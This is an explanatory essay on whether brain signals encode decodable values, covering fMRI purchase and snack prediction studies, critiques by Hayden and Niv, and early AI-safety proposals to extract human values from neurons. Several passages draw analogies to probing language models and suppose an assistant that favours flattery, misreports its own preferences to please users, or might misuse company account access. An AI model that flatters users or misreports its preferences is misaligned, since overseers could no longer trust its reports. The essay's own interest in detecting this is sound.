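The decoder's output would indicate that this person loves staplers and strongly dislikes headphones. It would still correctly predict that the person will select the stapler, so a researcher who checked it only against selections would think it worked well.

Most of the usual tests would not detect this mistake. The decoder could generalize to new products and new categories, because goal congruency applies to all of them. It could even pass a satiety test, because a snack that has lost its appeal is also a worse answer to "which do you want most?", so value and goal congruency would both drop. This also affects how to interpret the monkey experiments, since the monkeys were always choosing the juice they wanted.

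A probe in a language model could fail in the same way. If a developer asks an assistant to pick the most flattering of four replies as an example of what to avoid, the most flattering reply is the right answer. A probe trained on ordinary choices between replies might give it the highest score, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the assistant prefers flattery.

To avoid this, researchers can train the decoder on a mix of trials, with people told to choose the best item in half and the worst in the other half. Goal congruency then no longer predicts how much people like an item across the whole set. A decoder that still estimates liking correctly must be using something else, such as the separate reward signals that Frömer and colleagues found.

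## Predicting later choices from brain activity

Researchers have mostly recorded value signals while people were bidding or choosing. A developer worried about flattery would want to know an assistant's values before it answers real users. The closest counterpart in brain research is to scan people first and then predict their later choices. In several such experiments, the predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking people what they want is usually far more accurate, although brain activity has sometimes done better at forecasting what large numbers of other people will buy.

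### A few seconds before a purchase

For *Neural Predictors of Purchases* (2007), Knutson, Rick and colleagues scanned 26 people while they shopped with $20 per session. On each trial, a person saw a product for four seconds, then its price for four seconds, and then had four seconds to choose "yes" or "no". After each session the researchers picked one trial at random, and anyone who had said yes on that trial bought the product at the price shown.

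As soon as the product appeared, the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was more active before a purchase than before a refusal. While the price was on the screen, the medial prefrontal cortex was also more active before a purchase, and the right insula was less active. *Neural mechanisms of credit card spending*, which uses the same task, reports that activity in the striatum no longer predicts purchases reliably by the moment of choice.

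A model that combined the three signals predicted purchases with 60% accuracy. People bought only about 30% of the products, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been right about 70% of the time. The researchers therefore discarded refusals at random until purchases made up half of the data. The signals can't reflect preparation to press a particular button, because "yes" and "no" appeared only after the price, on random sides of the screen.

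Each product came up twice. The second time, people bought 87% of the products they had bought the first time and refused 95% of those they had refused, so inconsistent choices don't explain the low accuracy.

After the scan, people rated how much they wanted each product and reported what they would pay for it. Knutson and colleagues compared how well these answers and the brain signals predicted purchases, using a measure of fit that runs from 0 (explains nothing) to 1 (perfect). The answers scored 0.528, the brain signals 0.105, and the two together 0.533, so the scans added a little information but were much less predictive than the answers. *Implicit IAT Measures and Neurophysiological fNIRS Markers in Response to High-Engagement Advertising* wrongly cites the experiment as evidence that brain activity predicted purchases more accurately than ratings. The comparison somewhat favors the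 answers, because people gave them after choosing and may have adjusted them to match their choices.

A brain signal can also predict a choice without representing the value of the options. Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012), in *Appearance Matters*, predicted choices between food packages with up to 61.2% accuracy. One of the two brain areas they used processes visual information, so the decoder may have relied on the packages' appearance. *Predicting risky choices from brain activity patterns* reports high accuracy in a risk-taking task, based partly on areas involved in self-control that were more active before safe choices. That activity could reflect restraint rather than the value of either option.

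### Looking without choosing

The shoppers knew they were about to make a choice, but value signals also appear when people have nothing to choose. Lebreton and colleagues asked people to judge the age of paintings, faces and houses, and found that activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum still tracked how much people liked each one.

Tusche, Bode and Haynes (2010), in *Neural responses to unattended products predict later consumer choices*, tested whether such signals could predict what people would want to buy. One group looked closely at pictures of cars and rated how attractive they were. Another group saw the cars while a different task held their attention. Afterward, everyone said whether they would buy each car. Activity patterns in the insula and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted the answers equally well in both groups, so the brain seems to evaluate things even when a person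 isn't trying to. Participants only said what they would buy and made no real purchases, so the experiment can't show whether brain scans predict purchases better than asking people does.

In 2011, Ifat Levy and colleagues used brain activity to predict real choices. They first had people decide whether to play lotteries, to find the areas of each person's brain that carried a value signal. The same people then looked at DVDs, CDs, stationery and lotteries in the scanner, and later chose twice between every possible pair of items. Activity in those areas during the viewing predicted the later choices somewhat better than chance. However, every few trials during the viewing, people had to decide whether to buy one of the items, so they may have been considering purchases on the other trials too. In *Neural Random Utility* (2019), Webb, Levy and colleagues reanalyzed the data to estimate how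 much noise in the scans limited the accuracy of the predictions.

In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013), people made no choices in the scanner. They looked at pictures of 100 snacks, three times each. They knew they would have to eat some of one snack at the end, but not that they would get to choose between snacks. After the scan, the researchers asked them to choose one snack from each of 50 pairs, with each snack in only one pair.

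For each pair, the researchers subtracted the response to one snack from the response to the other in about 45,000 voxels. They fitted a weight to each voxel's difference, using the same kind of formula that turns a gap in utility into a choice probability. They used a penalty on large weights that set all but about 21 of them to zero. They trained the model on 48 pairs, predicted the choices for the other two, and repeated this until they had predicted every pair.

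The predictions were right 61.3% of the time across 17 people, slightly better than in Levy and colleagues' experiment. The model did clearly better than chance for nine of them, with 68% accuracy, but was only about 54% accurate for the other eight. The 68% is probably too high, because picking out the people with the best results raises the average even if everyone is equally predictable. Still, nine successes among 17 people is well above the one or so expected from luck alone.

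The model was just as confident when it failed, giving the snack it predicted an average probability of about 73% in both groups. Among the nine, its accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher when its confidence was 10 points higher. Among the other eight, confidence and accuracy were unrelated. Smith and colleagues checked whether attention, strength of preference or head movement explained the difference, and found no sign that any of them did. Someone using the model would therefore need a person's actual choices to know whether to trust its predictions for that person.

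In this experiment too, asking people to rate the snacks worked much better than scanning their brains. The snack they had chosen got the higher rating 85% to 90% of the time, though, as in the shopping experiment, they gave the ratings after choosing. The researchers didn't test whether the scans could improve on the ratings.

The model's success does not show that it was decoding value, either. Its accuracy fell when the researchers restricted it to the vmPFC and ventral striatum. They point out that areas that track attention or arousal can also help predict choices, because both tend to rise with value.

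### How a decoder can cheat

Smith and colleagues nearly reported a much higher accuracy for their model, well above 80%, from their first ten participants. Each participant chose one item from each of 200 random pairs made from the same 100 snacks, so the snacks in the test pairs had usually appeared in the training pairs as well. The researchers thought the accuracy was too good to be true.

Suppose a person picks chips over crackers and crackers over pretzels in the training pairs. Anyone could guess without a brain scan that they will pick chips over pretzels. The model can make the same prediction if it can tell the snacks apart. Among 45,000 voxels, probably one happened to respond strongly only to chips, another only to crackers and another only to pretzels. Training can give these voxels weights of 1, 0 and −1. The model then correctly predicts chips over pretzels, although none of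 the three voxels responds to value.

The researchers fixed this by using each snack in only one pair for the remaining 17 people. The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. If the held-out pairs contain tasks that also appear in training, a probe can score well by memorizing each task's rank.

### New items, new people and new decisions

A decoder might work on new items for the same person, on new people, or on a new kind of decision. The evidence differs a lot between these three cases.

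The snack experiment is good evidence for new items, at least for about half of the participants. To test the model on new people, the researchers switched from individuals to groups. They averaged the brain responses and ratings of a whole group and predicted whether each snack's average rating would fall in the top or bottom half. In one version, they trained and tested the model on the same 27 people. In another, they trained it on 14 people and tested it on the other 13, repeating this with 200 random splits. The snacks in the test were always new:

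| Trained on | Tested on | Correct | Model's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's choices | The same person's choices | 61% | 73% |
| A group's average ratings | The same group's average ratings | 73% | 79% |
| One group's average ratings | A different group's average ratings | 60% | 80% |

Averaging over a group cancels out much of the noise in individual scans, which probably explains the 73%. Most of this advantage disappeared when the model was applied to new people. Its predicted ratings explained 20% of the variation in the same group's ratings but only 9% in a new group's. The model's confidence stayed the same, so it could not be used to detect that the people were new.

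Gross, Woelbert and colleagues used a model trained on other people to predict a new person's preferences among imagined snacks and activities, which this experiment did not do.

None of the four main experiments tested a model on a new kind of decision. Smith and colleagues trained and tested their model on choices between snacks. Levy and colleagues came closer. They used decisions about lotteries to find the value areas, then predicted choices between goods such as DVDs. But only the location of the signal transferred, and people had also made decisions about the same goods in the scanner. Gross and colleagues' classifier carried over from snacks to activities, but imagining an evening out is very different from deciding to spend money on one.

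Smith and colleagues hope to use their method where researchers can't observe choices, for instance to estimate what people would pay to prevent damage to a coastline. They argue that if a model accurately predicts a wide enough range of decisions, it is reasonable to trust it on one that nobody can check. That is fair in principle, but a model that has only predicted snack choices is far from meeting that condition. AI developers have a similar problem, because the decisions they worry about most, such as whether an assistant would misuse access to a company's accounts, are often too dangerous to test under real conditions.

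### Forecasting what other people will buy

Some researchers use brain scans of a small group to forecast the behavior of a much larger public. Berns and Moore (2012) scanned a small group of adolescents while they listened to songs by little-known artists, then added up each song's sales over the next three years. Activity in the adolescents' ventral striatum correlated with sales, but their ratings of the songs did not predict sales.

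Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people while they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast which projects would raise enough money online in the following weeks, but the group's own choices did not. The researchers replicated this pattern in a second study. Tong and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to online videos. Brain activity at the start of a video helped forecast how often and for how long internet users watched it, beyond what conventional measures could predict.

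People's brain activity could forecast the market better than their own choices could. A possible explanation is that people have similar quick emotional responses to a project, but their final choices also depend on personal matters, such as whether they already give to a similar cause. The crowdfunding results fit this explanation. Activity in the nucleus accumbens predicted both the choices of the people in the scanner and the market outcome, while activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted only their choices.

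These forecasts call for some caution because they rest on small groups of people and, in the crowdfunding case, on only a few dozen projects. A researcher with several brain areas and time points to choose from can also find one that matches past sales by chance, so the replications are more persuasive than the original findings. Even a reliable forecast of the market wouldn't show that the decoder had read any one person's values, and the forecast may work because it leaves out what is particular to that person.

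### Do economists need any of this?

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* that brain data are irrelevant to theories of choice. Economic theory uses utility only to summarize choices, they argued, so no brain scan could contradict it. Economists would have a reason to prefer one account of the brain over another only if the two predicted different choices, and then they could observe the choices themselves.

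This argument works well against some of Knutson and colleagues' conclusions. They took the insula's response as evidence that paying is immediately unpleasant, rather than that people see a price as other things they could have bought. They suggest that credit cards may lead people to overspend by dulling this unpleasantness. But an economist can test that without brain scans, by comparing what people buy with cards and with cash.

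Gul and Pesendorfer's argument is weaker when there are no choices to observe. Smith and colleagues wanted to predict choices that people had not yet made, which economists already try to do with surveys, rather than test a theory of choice. The argument also doesn't apply to AI safety, where a developer has good reason to tell an honest assistant from a flattering one even if both give the same answers in every test.

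In *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, Bernheim (2008) takes a position between the skeptics and the enthusiasts. Bernheim imagines a confused graduate student who discovers how to predict which customers will buy milk by checking whether they reach for a carton. The prediction is accurate but useless to an economist, who wants to know how purchases depend on things like prices and income. Bernheim sees the same problem in predictions from brain activity during a decision, such as those by Knutson and colleagues. Their shoppers could not have been already reaching for the button, because the positions of "yes" and "no" were random, but they may still have been making up their minds when the researchers recorded the signal.

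Bernheim is more hopeful about measuring people's responses to options when they have no choice to make. If those responses have a stable relationship to choices, researchers could use them to infer choices that nobody has observed. Bernheim later tested this idea with Smith and colleagues. The milk objection doesn't apply to that experiment, because people didn't know they would be choosing. But the relationship was useful for only about half of them, and became much weaker when the researchers moved to a new group.

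Scans should also be compared with simply asking people hypothetical questions. According to Smith and colleagues, people's answers tend to overstate what they would pay and to favor options that seem virtuous. Scans would be most valuable where answers are biased in these ways, but people in the snack experiment had little reason to misreport what they liked. Training an assistant to please its users may give it a much stronger incentive to misreport, for example by claiming to prefer honest answers.

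## The argument that brains choose without computing values

Gul and Pesendorfer thought economists could ignore any values that neuroscientists found in the brain. Hayden and Niv, who are neuroscientists, suspect that in many experiments the brain wasn't computing values. They accept that people can work out what something is worth to them when they need to. But they argue that brains usually choose in other ways, and that their colleagues have treated valuation as a fact rather than a hypothesis.

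In this argument, "value" means a single number for the worth of one item, on a scale that covers every kind of item, that doesn't depend on what else is on offer. By this definition, a brain that registered only that it prefers an apple to cereal would have a preference but no values. Other researchers use the word more loosely, so part of the dispute is about which signals should be called values.

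Because researchers infer value from choices, anything else that affects choices can look like value in a recording. Suppose a monkey tends to repeat its last choice and has just had a run of grape juice. It picks grape more often than it would from preference alone, so the researcher's estimate of grape's value goes up. The activity of neurons that track the habit will correlate with that estimate, even though those neurons don't encode the value of grape juice.

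The correlation would still be persuasive if brains had no other way to compare unlike things. In *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making*, Sripada calls this the "How else?" argument. To compare twenty goods, a chooser would need to store either 190 exchange rates, one for each pair, or just twenty values. Hayden and Niv argue that a chooser may need neither exchange rates nor values.

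### Rules of thumb and bee swarms

Someone choosing between two flats could follow a simple rule: take the larger one if the rents are within $100 of each other, and otherwise take the cheaper one.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 50 m² |
| B | $1,080 | 60 m² |
| C | $1,160 | 70 m² |

A flat hunter chooses flat B over flat A because the rents are similar and B is larger. They choose C over B for the same reason. But they choose A over C, because C costs $160 more than A. Each choice is quick and reasonable, but the choices are circular, so no set of values for the three flats fits them all.

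The rule is a version of the priority heuristic, in which people compare options on the most important attribute and move on to the next only if the difference is too small to matter. According to Hayden and Niv, this heuristic reproduces many well-known quirks in how people choose between gambles. When people in laboratory studies choose which facts to look up, they also tend to compare all the options on one attribute before looking at the next. Someone computing a value for each option would more naturally look up all the attributes of one option before moving to another.

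A researcher could still find a "value signal" in the flat hunter's brain. When rents vary widely, the hunter usually chooses cheap flats, so values fitted to the choices would fall as rent rises. The activity of neurons that represented only rent would correlate closely with those values.

Hayden and Niv's other example is a swarm of honeybees choosing a new home. Sites differ in about twenty ways that matter to the bees, such as size, exposure to wind and safety from predators. A scout checks only three or four of these, and not very accurately. If the site seems good enough, the scout returns and signals its quality to the others. Sites compete for supporters, and a site with more supporters attracts still more, until the swarm settles on one. The swarm can choose well even though no bee evaluates a whole site. The number of supporters would correlate with a site's quality, but much of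 that number would result from supporters attracting more supporters.

This understates how much the swarm represents value. Each scout reports a site's quality on a single scale, and if a hundred scouts visited a site and checked four features each, they would cover every feature about twenty times. The swarm as a whole could hold a decent estimate of the site's value, spread over many bees, much as a population of noisy neurons can. But it has no separate stage for comparing finished values.

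Sripada concedes that people who use a shortcut don't choose directly by value. But they first have to pick a shortcut, and they are good at matching it to the problem. They look at one or two attributes when those are enough and consider more when they aren't. Experiments by Lieder and Griffiths favored a model in which people learn how well each strategy works after accounting for the time it takes.

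This reply assigns values to strategies instead of options. A decoder could perhaps read how worthwhile the flat hunter finds the rent rule, but it would find no overall value for flat B. Hayden and Niv's objection therefore holds for choices that people make by shortcut. It doesn't fit the monkeys' choices between bundles of juice. The monkeys traded one juice for the other along smooth curves, whereas under the flat hunter's rule no amount of extra space makes up for a rent difference of more than $100.

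### Four actions and no values

Reinforcement learning provides a clearer case of choosing without values. In the actor-critic scheme, the critic's expectation determines how much the actor's tendency to repeat an action changes after each choice:

change in tendency = learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)

This rule explains how the learner in Hayden and Niv's juice example can lose track of what its four actions yield. If it starts by trying all four equally often, it gets 2.25 drops on average, so the critic comes to expect 2.25. Once the learner mostly takes a three-drop action, the critic expects about 3:

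| Action | Drops | Received minus expected, early on | Received minus expected, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −1.25 | −2 |
| Second | 2 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Third | 3 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Fourth | 3 | +0.75 | 0 |

Early on, the tendencies to take the third and fourth actions each grow when the learner tries those actions. If it happens to try the third more often, that tendency grows faster, the learner takes the third action even more, and the critic's expectation climbs toward 3. By then the fourth action is no better than expected, so trying it no longer strengthens the tendency to take it. The tendencies can end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0.

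Rewards of 2, 1, 3 and 0 drops could have led to the same four numbers. We can't recover the amounts from the critic either, because it holds only one number for the whole situation.

People may sometimes learn like this. Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Li and Daw in which people chose between two options and then saw what both would have paid. Their behavior and brain signals suggested that they adjusted the two options in opposite directions, as if learning which to favor rather than what each was worth. The preference for a losing symbol over a winning one in Palminteri and colleagues' experiment supports the same idea, though partly rescaled values can also explain it.

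Sripada replies that such a learner still depends on a common currency, but uses it during learning instead of during choice. To judge whether an action turned out better than expected, the learner has to put food, safety and everything else it seeks on one scale. Hayden and Niv acknowledge this, so the two sides agree on how the algorithm works and disagree mainly about what to call it. The timing matters for decoding, because at the moment of choice there may be only a tendency toward an action to decode. Sripada also argues that a well-learned policy conveys information about value, since it identifies the best action. But it doesn't reveal which action is second best or how much better one action is than another.

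The four-action example is also easier than the experiments it is meant to explain. Each of its actions always gives the same reward, while Padoa-Schioppa and Assad varied the amounts of juice from trial to trial. With zero to ten units of each of two juices, there are 121 possible pairs of offers. A learner could memorize a response to each pair, but it would need a general rule to handle a new one. If it likes juice A twice as much as juice B, the simplest rule is to compare twice the amount of A with the amount of B, which is very close to computing two values.

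### A network that learned to choose between goods

Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained simulated brain circuits on choices of this kind. Each of the 20 networks had 256 units, four-fifths of them excitatory and the rest inhibitory, roughly as in the cortex. The networks learned five tasks, including choices between two goods, between gambles and between bundles. They received the amounts and probabilities as inputs, but had to learn from rewards how much each good was worth. The training method adjusts the policy directly, using a critic, so it is one of the methods that Hayden and Niv propose as an alternative to valuation.

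Value variables appeared anyway, in units that resembled the three cell types in the monkey OFC. At the peak, around 40% to 50% of units carried a signal for the main variables, although a variable had to explain only 0.5% of a unit's activity to count.

The researchers then cut the connections among the units, leaving only those from the inputs. The networks could no longer choose, but their activity still contained information about value. The networks therefore seem to have computed values first and compared them afterward, a sequence that Hayden and Niv doubt. Silencing the excitatory units that tracked the chosen value made choices less accurate, so those units contributed to the choices.

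The researchers varied the worth of one good across fifty more networks. The strength of the input connections for that good closely followed the exchange rate implied by each network's choices. A network's preference for a good was therefore stored in its connections and affected its activity only when the good was on offer.

Another ten networks were trained on gambles in which the amount and the probability never varied together. They then chose accurately between gambles that combined the two in new ways, which a memorized list of responses couldn't explain.

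Battista and colleagues' model doesn't show that brains compute values, and part of the result was built into its training. The reward was already a single number, the worth of the good multiplied by its amount, so the networks never had to find a common scale for different goods. The networks also had to predict that number, because the critic read from the same units as the actor. Networks without a critic might develop weaker value signals.

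But the model is an answer to one part of Hayden and Niv's argument. A learner can acquire its policy directly and still compute values as a step in making each choice. So evidence that brains learn policies is not evidence that they lack values to decode.

### Value as one part of a map

Some neuroscientists accept that the OFC carries value signals but doubt that signaling value is its main function. Moneta, Grossman and Schuck (2024) argue in *Representational spaces in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that the OFC and the vmPFC represent the "task state", which is everything a chooser needs to know to predict the outcome of a choice, including things it can't currently see. The brain would then hold a kind of map of the task, with value as one feature.

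In one of their experiments, people learned how many points various colors and directions of motion were worth. They then chose between two moving, colored stimuli after a cue indicated whether color or motion counted. The researchers selected voxels in the vmPFC solely for their response to value. They could also tell from these voxels which feature counted, although the possible points were the same for both.

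These voxels also carried the value that the options would have had under the other rule. This irrelevant value influenced the signal less when the voxels represented the current rule more strongly. A decoder could therefore pick up what an option would be worth for a goal the person isn't pursuing.

Single neurons mix variables too. Moneta and colleagues describe a monkey experiment in which most OFC neurons responded to both the flavor and the probability of a juice reward. Across the population, the two variables lay along nearly independent directions, so a suitable weighted sum of the neurons' activity could still separate them. Artificial networks contain similar mixtures. One network learned to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action, yet its last layer grouped game situations by appearance and the play they called for, as well as by value. However, a comparison of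 this network with people's brain scans found no match in the OFC or vmPFC.

Value signals can also be mixed with signals of the decision itself. Azab and Hayden (2017), in *Correlates of decisional dynamics in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, recorded neurons in this area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, while monkeys saw two gambles, one after the other. The neurons' coding of the first gamble's value depended partly on the coming choice, and their coding of the second gamble's value depended on it entirely. Hayden and Niv take results like this to mean that pure value signals may not exist. That conclusion is too broad, because offer value cells in the OFC track the value of a juice whether or not the monkey takes it.

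The task-map view counts strongly against calling the OFC a value area, but only weakly against the claim that it contains value signals. Mixed signals make a decoder harder to interpret and make it more important to train the decoder under several goals.

### Goods with no exchange rate

In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown question whether a common scale exists. They describe a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index of 62, a measure of how often other researchers cite their work, and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The university can compare the candidates' research or their teaching, but Walasek and Brown argue that nothing determines how much research makes up for three points of teaching.

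They call research value and teaching value "covering values", meaning standards for making comparisons for a particular purpose. Trade-offs make sense within one covering value. For example, a lecturer might make up for being slightly less conscientious by being outgoing, because both traits contribute to teaching.

Choosers without an exchange rate can still use rankings, but these can lead to trouble. Suppose the university ranks three candidates on research, teaching and administration, and prefers whoever wins on two of the three:

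| Standard | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A | B | C |
| Teaching | B | C | A |
| Administration | C | A | B |

Suppose that, of three options, A beats B on research and administration, B beats C on research and teaching, and C beats A on teaching and administration. Each option then loses to another on two of the three criteria, so counting wins doesn't produce an overall best. Walasek and Brown connect this kind of problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which limits how consistently anyone can combine several rankings into one. They see the inconsistencies in people's everyday choices as a natural result, although they admit they can't prove that a common scale doesn't exist.

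Sripada answers that inconsistent choices can arise even with a common scale. Suppose employers like two candidates equally, A for personality and B for work ethic, and then a third candidate, S, who closely resembles A, also applies. In one model, attention shifts between the two attributes while support for each candidate builds up. B wins when attention is mostly on work ethic, and A and S split the wins when it is mostly on personality. If each happens half the time, B keeps 50% of the choices while A drops from 50% to 25%, which is roughly what happens in experiments.

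So inconsistency is poor evidence against a common scale. But the model assumes that support from personality and support from work ethic can be added together, which is what Walasek and Brown reject. Choices between juices can't settle this either, because a monkey may judge all of them by one standard, such as how pleasant they are to drink.

The objection would also matter for language models. An assistant might judge medical answers by accuracy and condolence messages by warmth, with no fixed rule for trading one against the other. A probe could read both standards correctly and still fail to predict how the assistant answers a medical question from someone who is grieving.

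### Two small drinks and one large one

Hayden and Niv propose a test that could strengthen the evidence for value neurons. An experimenter shows a monkey two pictures together for the first time, each promising 0.1 ml of juice. Neurons that signal value on a common scale should respond to the pair as they do to a different picture that promises 0.2 ml. If the neurons only signal which picture is on the screen, there is no reason to expect the two responses to match. In 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test, and nobody seems to have published exactly this version since.

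The closest later experiment used people instead of monkeys. In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025) had 14 people bid on food and consumer goods, singly and in pairs, and scanned them on three days. People bid less for a pair than the total they bid for its two items separately. According to the fitted formula, they would bid about $6.70 for a pair of different items worth $4 each, and about $5.90 for two copies of the same $4 item.

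In several prefrontal areas, a decoder trained on single items could predict the value of pairs, and in five of those areas a decoder trained on pairs could also predict the value of single items. But the signal in the vmPFC rose less steeply with value for pairs than for single items, even though the two kinds of trial came in random order. A $4 item and a $4 pair could therefore produce different readings. Participants chose only between a sum of money and either an item or a pair, so the experiment can't show how the brain would compare an item with a pair directly.

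These results don't count against value signals, because people valued the pairs at less than the sum of their parts. The juice test avoids this problem, since two drinks of 0.1 ml amount to one drink of 0.2 ml, but neurons that tracked only the expected amount of juice would also pass it. A better version would show a picture for apple juice together with one for grape juice, and compare the neurons' response with their response to an amount of a third juice that the monkey likes as much as the two together.

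Pastor-Bernier and colleagues had already done something similar in 2019 with their equally good bundles of juice, though Hayden and Niv don't cite it. One neuron fired more for a balanced mixture than for two lopsided ones, and the monkey also preferred the balanced mixture. All three mixtures lay on a straight line on the graph of the two amounts, so a neuron that added up the juices at a fixed rate would never have responded most to the middle one. Seak, Volkmann and colleagues (2021), in *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, extended the approach to people choosing between bundles of two milkshakes, and found signals in areas including the striatum and the midbrain.

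The bundle experiments don't fully replace the test that Hayden and Niv propose. That test would use combinations of pictures that the animal has never seen together, whereas these monkeys had learned to read amounts from bars on a screen. But the experiments make it unlikely that the neurons were only identifying pictures or measuring liquid.

### The relativity problem

Hayden and Niv would be more convinced if the neurons' response also stayed the same when a preference changed for reasons unrelated to the item's worth. Researchers can cause such changes, for instance by directing people's attention to an item.

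Suppose that after such training a person switches from crackers to chips. If the supposed value neurons now fire more for chips, the training may have changed the value of chips, or the neurons may only track preference. If their firing stays the same, they may signal the true value, or they may have no role in the choice. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need a measure of value that doesn't depend on behavior, and none exists. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem", by analogy with Einstein's physics, which has no external frame of reference. They note that activity in supposed value areas changes after such training.

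Like neuroscientists studying value, the makers of early thermometers had no independent measure of what they were studying, but they could check whether different instruments agreed. Neuroscientists can compare choices with bids, effort or licking, and in the satiety experiment by Pastor-Bernier and colleagues, the monkeys' licking agreed with their choices. In people, however, different ways of measuring value often give conflicting results. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people construct their preferences when asked for them, so there may be no single value behind the conflicting measures.

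Padoa-Schioppa's group tries to separate value from preference by dividing a choice into stages. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* distinguishes computing values, comparing them, and later steps such as turning the decision into an eye movement, and looks for the stage at which each bias arises. If a bias appeared in a monkey's choices but not in its offer value cells, value and preference would differ measurably. The relativity problem remains, because researchers identified offer value cells from choices. But the approach makes testable predictions, and electrical stimulation experiments confirmed some of them.

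Neurons that track preference are just as useful for predicting choices as neurons that track value, so the relativity problem hardly matters for prediction. It matters more for finding out whether a choice reflects what the chooser really cares about.

The more serious possibility for a decoder is that a habit, a shortcut or a policy produces the choice without the brain computing a value that could be read at the time. This seems least likely when a chooser is consistent across new mixtures of goods, and most likely when it repeats a familiar choice, as the well-practiced rats did without their OFC. Hayden and Niv's doubts about monkeys choosing between juices now look too strong, but they are right that researchers should first establish that a task involves valuation.

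## Proposals to recover human values for AI from brain signals

Some writers on AI safety thought value neurons might also help developers set an AI system's goals. If brains store what people want as a measurable quantity, developers might be able to read human values from brains instead of trying to write them down. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an unusually bold version of this claim in 2011.

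In an online tutorial based mainly on a textbook by the neuroeconomist Paul Glimcher, Muehlhauser wrote that an option's utility to a human is the average firing rate of certain neurons in the last stage of the brain's choice circuit. He described these utilities as real numbers from 0 to 1,000, whose natural unit is action potentials (a neuron's electrical pulses) per second.

Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2011), then applied this to a problem in AI in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. That would require combining many people's preferences, and Arrow's theorem limits how well rankings can be combined. Firing rates seemed able to show how strongly a person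 prefers one option to another, which rankings can't.

Wei Dai objected in the comments that few people think rankings are the main obstacle. Economists can already use choices between gambles to measure the relative strength of one person's preferences. But the zero and the unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, so there is no obvious way to add two people's utilities.

A shared unit of pulses per second doesn't solve this. Suppose Ann's neurons fire 40 times a second for a concert and 20 for a film, while Ben's fire 30 times for the concert and 60 for the film. If we add their rates, the film wins 80 to 70. If Ben's neurons fired half as fast for everything, the concert would win 55 to 50, although neither person's preferences had changed.

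Another reader objected to the neuroscience, arguing that firing rates are only part of how neurons carry information and that groups of neurons can signal a quantity faster together. Someone else replied that these group signals are still made of firing rates, and that the real dispute is whether the exact timing of pulses adds anything. Muehlhauser answered that the best models of the choice circuit used firing rates to predict choices. That supports using firing rates for prediction, but not treating them as a natural unit of utility, since neurons rescale their firing to the range of options on offer.

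Muehlhauser knew that the choice neurons signal relative values, and inferred that other neurons must encode more absolute ones. Someone who had learned to prefer $1,000 to $100 and $1 million to $100,000, but who stored only relative values, might then choose $1,000 over $100,000. People mostly avoid such mistakes, although participants in a study by Palminteri and colleagues made a similar one when they preferred a losing symbol to a winning one.

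### Three valuation systems

In 2012 Muehlhauser suggested that a consistent utility function might be hidden in one part of the brain. The idea drew on work by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, who describes three systems that value options in different ways.

The habitual (or "model-free") system stores how well an action has worked before. An animal that has learned to press a lever for cheese may keep pressing after someone poisons the cheese, because this system stores a value for pressing but not what pressing leads to. The reflexive (or "Pavlovian") system produces built-in responses, such as approaching food and withdrawing from danger. In one experiment, food was set up to move away when animals approached it and closer when they retreated, but they couldn't stop approaching. The model-based system predicts where each action will lead and evaluates the outcome, so an animal using it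 can stop pressing the lever as soon as it learns about the poison. This system needs much more computation than the other two.

People's choices are often too inconsistent for any utility function to fit them. Muehlhauser hoped that the inconsistency comes from conflict between the brain's decision systems, and that the model-based system is consistent on its own. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) suggested in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that researchers might extract a person's utility function from that system. An earlier method had treated inconsistent choices as random errors around a true utility function. Muehlhauser and Helm wanted to use neuroscience to predict when the other systems cause the errors.

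The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose a shopper buys chips on seven trips out of ten and fruit on the other three. If the errors are random, the shopper prefers chips. But the shopper may have bought chips out of habit and fruit only after stopping to think. In that case the shopper's model-based system assigns fruit the higher value, and an AI acting on that system's values would always buy fruit.

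Recordings might show which system produced each choice, but they can't show that the shopper's deliberate choices should count instead of the habitual ones. Yudkowsky worried that people would agree to keep only the tidy system, and then someone would point out that love and friendship were in the other two. Another reader noted that natural selection could act only on the combined behavior of all three systems, so there was no reason to trust any one alone.

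Muehlhauser judged the systems by which one we would endorse on reflection. This test seems to favor the model-based system, because reflection is deliberate thinking and probably depends heavily on that system. Still, a person might well reflect and conclude that spontaneous affection matters more than any plan. Either way, choosing between the systems is a value judgment. Muehlhauser also acknowledged that nobody knew whether the model-based system had a coherent utility function to extract.

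### Complexity, feelings and culture

Muehlhauser and Helm are less hopeful in most of their paper, where they argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. They rely largely on thought experiments about giving moral theories to a very powerful AI, and add evidence from psychology and the same neuroscience. The brain combines habitual and model-based valuations, may add up separate values for an object's properties, and judges options against a reference point that shifts with attention and ownership. People can't simply report their values either. In one experiment, men chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photo. Few noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

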